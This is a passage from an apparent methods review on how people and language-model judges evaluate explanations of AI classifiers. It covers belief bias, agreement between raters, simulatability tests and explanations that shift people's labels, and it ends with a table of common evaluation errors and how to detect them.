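In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) gives a standard example: if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument with cats in place of birds.

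*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that people rated an explanation more highly when it highlighted the words they expected. Before the study, the researchers had noticed that they too considered an explanation good if it picked out the words they would have chosen. Chen and colleagues' experiment on income predictions also found a small effect of this kind.

The evidence is mixed. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people found some explanations useful even though these did not help them detect misinformation. The researchers suspected that the explanations had reinforced what people already believed, but found no strong evidence for this. People mostly kept their initial decisions whatever kind of explanation they saw. An evaluator who studied only people shown one kind of explanation could easily have mistaken this general reluctance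 to change decisions for an effect of the explanation.

### How far raters agree

Raters often disagree about explanations even when the underlying question has an answer. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined 850 pairs of experienced forecasters who had scored the same written reasons for forecasts. Their average agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters and uses the same scale as Fleiss's kappa.

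Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found almost no agreement on how faithful a piece of reasoning was, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.018 at most. Ten people had rated 30 items in Korean, and three had rated 200 in English. The two people who did both shifted their scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points between them, though the subject matter changed along with the language. (Shin's own measure of faithfulness is whether the evidence provided supports the reasoning, which is not the same as whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation.)

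Low agreement among raters does not prove that a task is subjective. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) attributes its raters' low agreement about hate speech explanations to human label variation. That may be right, but vague questions could also have caused the disagreement.

Separating raters by their own labels also helps when measuring agreement. Suppose ten people rate an explanation. The six who share the model's label all give it a 4, and the four who chose a different label all give it a 2. The ratings look unreliable because 24 of the 45 pairs of raters gave different ratings, even though everyone within each group agrees. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* removed explanations with low agreement before averaging the rest. On a subjective task, that would remove many of the explanations whose ratings depend most on whether raters agree with the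 model's label.

For the same reason, a plausibility score needs to appear next to the ceiling that annotators' own disagreement sets.

### Predicting the model's next output

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. A test of it compares the person's predictions with the model's outputs, so it needs no correct label. For example, after seeing the attribution to "Your generation", D can try to predict how the classifier will label "Some people want everything for free". D's own view of either comment doesn't affect the score.

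Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such a test on image classifiers with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, and some also saw an attribution for each. They then predicted the model's outputs for seven new images without any explanations. They did this three times. The score is:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

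Here f(x) is the model's output, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the person's prediction of it after studying K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is their prediction after studying the same examples without explanations. One classifier told wolves from huskies largely by the background. After three rounds, people who had seen explanations from the attribution method Grad-CAM predicted the classifier's outputs correctly 84.1% of the time, versus 62.9% for people who had not, so the score is 1.34.

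Hiding the explanations during the test is important because an "explanation" that merely encoded the model's label would otherwise get a perfect score. Colin and colleagues also gave some people highlights unrelated to the model. Their overall scores were 0.95 for the wolves and huskies, 1.02 for a task with leaves and 0.94 for a task with two kinds of fox, so merely having something to look at did not help.

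Three of the six attribution methods helped significantly with the wolves and huskies, three helped with the leaves, and none helped with the foxes. Methods that did well on deletion tests were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. An attribution can correctly show which parts of an image the model uses without helping people understand which features it detects there.

In the wolf and husky test, the model was wrong about half the images shown, so people could not score well by just identifying the animal themselves. A fully subjective label has no correct answer for a classifier to get wrong, but an evaluator can balance the test around each reader's own opinions instead. Half of A's comments would be ones that A and the classifier label differently, and D would get a different set, chosen the same way. Without this balancing, the classifier might match A on 80% of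 comments and D on 50%. If both simply answered with their own opinions, A would appear to understand the classifier much better, although neither had learned anything about it.

Experiments by González and colleagues show how much this can affect a comparison of methods. They asked 123 people to predict the answers of two models that found answers to factual questions in short passages. One model was fairly accurate, and the other had learned to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word, which a person would almost never do. Some participants saw the ten words with the highest scores from Integrated Gradients or from plain gradients, a simpler method that measures how steeply the output responds to each word.

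| Model | Explanation | Predicted the model's answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 45% | 46% |
| Accurate | Integrated Gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Accurate | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Inaccurate | None | 16% | 48% |
| Inaccurate | Integrated Gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Inaccurate | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

Integrated Gradients did better with the accurate model, but plain gradients did better with the inaccurate one, where people could not rely on what they already believed. The highlights were visible during the test and may have given away some answers, so the gains over no explanation probably overstate what people learned. The comparison between the two methods is fairer because both highlighted the same number of words.

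In a second experiment, 48 people looked at explanations from two models and chose the one they expected to perform better. When one model was much worse, they were right 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the weaker model was still reasonably good, the figures were 52% and 85%.

González and colleagues recommend testing models of different quality, removing time pressure and ambiguous examples, and using fictional domains in which nobody has prior beliefs. Removing ambiguous examples is a bad idea for subjective tasks if it also removes the comments people disagree about. But testing several models suits these tasks well. An evaluator could train one classifier on A's labels and another on D's, then check whether A and D can each learn to predict both classifiers.

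A language model can replace the human reader in these tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has one model predict another's answer to a related question, with and without the other model's written explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour, but a moderator may not be able to use that information. A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the explanation may be at fault or the model may behave too strangely for anyone to predict. Akhavan Rahnama raises this problem for tests with people.

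Language models also don't always give the same output twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore weak evidence about the faithfulness of a model's explanations. If a model calls a comment offensive in 70% of runs, even someone who always makes the best prediction, "offensive", will be right only 70% of the time. It makes more sense to ask readers to predict the percentage. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so an evaluator should record the answers the model gives when it isn't asked to explain them.

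### When the explanation changes the label

People may change their own labels after reading an explanation. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The participants then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o and answered again.

| Explanation | Agreed with the AI, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
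|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 63.4%, 68.3% | 5.48, 5.85 |
| Three points | 59.1%, 75.3% | 5.11, 5.60 |

The AI's labels matched the publisher's known leaning only about half the time, but people became more confident whether or not they matched. People's odds of switching labels were about three times as high with the longer explanations. Wang and colleagues always showed the label and the explanation together, so the label alone may have caused some of the change. They also had no group that answered twice without the AI's help, and people might become more confident just from rereading an extract.

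When there is a correct answer, researchers can separate good changes of mind from bad ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who disagreed with an AI's suggestion switched to it 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. If D switches to "offensive", there is no correct answer to judge the switch against. An evaluator could still show one group an explanation for "offensive" and a similar group an equally well-written one for "not offensive". If about as many people in each group move towards the label their explanation supports, the explanations are mainly persuading them. Asking them again a few weeks later would show whether the change lasts.

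Explanations can also make annotators agree more by moving their labels in the same direction. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) had 11 people decide whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Seven worked without explanations and eight with key words and short reasons from GPT-3.5; four did both. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 15.65% higher with explanations. But the share of posts labelled as sponsored rose from 54.64% to 59.81%, and the majority label matched GPT's on 90.5% of posts, up from 85.5%.

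The annotators never saw GPT's label, though they could often have guessed it from the reasons. Bertaglia and colleagues had told GPT to favour "sponsored" when uncertain, to catch undisclosed advertising. The increase may partly reflect that instruction.

The results from the four people who worked both ways are the most informative, because differences between individuals can't explain them. The share of posts they called sponsored hardly changed (53.12% and 54.50%), but agreement between their majority label and GPT's rose from 78.5% to 87%. They seem to have changed which posts they called sponsored more than how many. This is weak evidence, because there were only four people and they saw every post twice, but an evaluator who looked only at the share of posts called sponsored would have missed the change.

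Whether an influencer received something for a post is a matter of fact, so agreeing with GPT may have made the labels more accurate. For offensiveness, the same rise in agreement could mean that D and E gave up their own views because of the explanations. Researchers who want to know how opinions differ should collect labels before anyone sees an explanation.

### Working moderators

Most of these studies used online volunteers or crowdworkers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts were shown alone, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with tags marking the attack's target and type.

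The policy rule made no difference to moderators' speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, without a significant change in accuracy. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. The three slower moderators had all worked with the tags first, when they were probably still getting used to unfamiliar posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, while most said they looked at the policy rule only when in doubt.

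The explanations came from an existing dataset, not from a model. The researchers made 10% of them wrong on purpose and added another 10% of posts that broke no rule. The best model at the time had an F1 score of only about 53% when producing such tags, so the time saved in practice might have been smaller.

Calabrese and colleagues assume that the policy determines the right answer for each post. This suits moderators who apply a detailed policy, but it means the study can't show how explanations affect judgements the policy leaves open. Accuracy could also stay the same if wrong explanations led moderators to remove ten harmless posts and right ones stopped them from removing ten others. Counting changes post by post would reveal this.

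Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about hate speech. They also cite evidence that crowdworkers often change their minds over time without any new information. Any study of changed labels therefore needs a control group that judges the same posts twice with no explanation.

### Using raters' written reasons

A low score is easier to interpret if the rater explains it. D might give the attribution to "Your generation" a 2 because D doesn't find the comment offensive. B might also give it a 2, but because the attribution misses the accusation of greed, and only B's reason is a criticism of the explanation.

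*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to turn such reasons into numbers. Crowdworkers rated whether answers to questions about news articles were complete or missed minor, major or all relevant information, and wrote down why. GPT-4 then used a rubric to convert each rating and reason into a score from 0 to 100, deducting, for instance, between 5 and 30 points for a missing minor detail.

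Three experts scored 145 of the judgements using the same rubric. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points with the rubric and 12.9 without it. A fixed conversion that gave every "missing minor" rating 70 and every "missing major" rating 30 differed by 10.1 points. With the rubric, GPT-4 was much closer to the experts than the fixed conversion on "missing minor" ratings (7.9 points against 15.1), but slightly further off on "missing major" ones (14.4 against 12.8).

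The correlation between crowdworkers barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32, which is not a failure because Wadhwa and colleagues wanted to keep real differences of opinion.

With a rubric for explanations, evaluators could deduct no points for objections to the label. B's 2 would then stay low, but D's would be best treated as missing, since D has given no opinion of the explanation. Whoever writes the rubric still has to decide whether an explanation should lose 10 points or 40 for leaving out the accusation of greed, and A and B would probably choose differently. Evaluators should therefore publish the original scores and reasons along with the rescaled scores. The method has also been tested only on answers that people can check against an article.

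### Language models as judges

Language models can score explanations far more cheaply than people, but they don't necessarily give the same scores. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) found significant differences between how GPT-4o, a smaller Mistral model and human judges assessed the same explanations. A model's rating of an explanation therefore depends on which model the evaluator uses.

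Lu and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people rate rationales for informativeness, readability, soundness and awareness of uncertainty. Scoring awareness of uncertainty separately is a good idea, because a high average could obscure a fluent rationale's failure to acknowledge disagreement. But GPT-4o also wrote the reference rationales used in training. The high scores it gave may partly reflect that the trained models had learned to write like GPT-4o, so the human ratings are better evidence.

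An evaluator can find out whose view a model judge encodes by having it label each comment in a separate session, then comparing its scores with those of each group of raters. Suppose the judge labels the invented comment offensive and gives the attribution 4.0, which is close to the 4.2 from raters who share that label and far from the 2.1 from those who don't. If this pattern holds across many comments, the judge's scores reflect one side's view. Its average error against the whole panel would not reveal this, especially if most of the panel is on that side.

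Another check is to give the judge equally careful reasons for "offensive" and "not offensive". A judge that consistently rates the reason for its own label higher has the same bias as a human rater. It may help to tell the judge to rate as D would, but only D's actual ratings can show whether it has done so. An evaluator who switches models has to repeat these checks, because the new judge's labels may match a different group's.

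Model judges are safer for narrow checks that don't depend on anyone's view of the label, such as whether the words quoted in an explanation appear in the comment.

### Errors and their signs

Most errors in these evaluations produce a recognisable pattern if the evaluator has kept individual responses and included the right control group.

| Error | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Raters score the label instead of the explanation | The gap between rater groups is as large for random highlights as for real ones |
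| The mix of raters decides which method wins | The ranking changes when both panels are weighted to the same mix |
| Readers predict the model from their own opinions | They do well where they agree with the model and badly where they don't |
| The explanation gives away the output | Readers' accuracy drops to the level of the untrained group once the explanation is hidden |
| The explanation persuades without informing | People move towards whichever label it supports |
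| Higher agreement comes from copying the model | Labels move closer to the model's as agreement rises |
| A second look causes the change | People who answer twice without an explanation change just as much |
| The evaluator drops contested cases | The excluded comments have more evenly divided votes than the rest |
| A model judge takes one side | Its scores are much closer to one group of raters than to the other |
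| The result depends on one run | The score changes with a new random seed or a repeated prompt |

Several of these checks need enough raters on each side, which a random panel may not provide. If a panel splits 8 to 2 in favor of the label, the score from people who reject it is an average of only two ratings. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of about one point, an average of two has a standard error of about 0.7, compared with 0.22 for an average of 20. An evaluator can first collect labels from a large pool, then invite equal numbers from each side to rate the explanation. The evaluator must also report the pool's original split, or readers may conclude that opinion on the comment was evenly divided.
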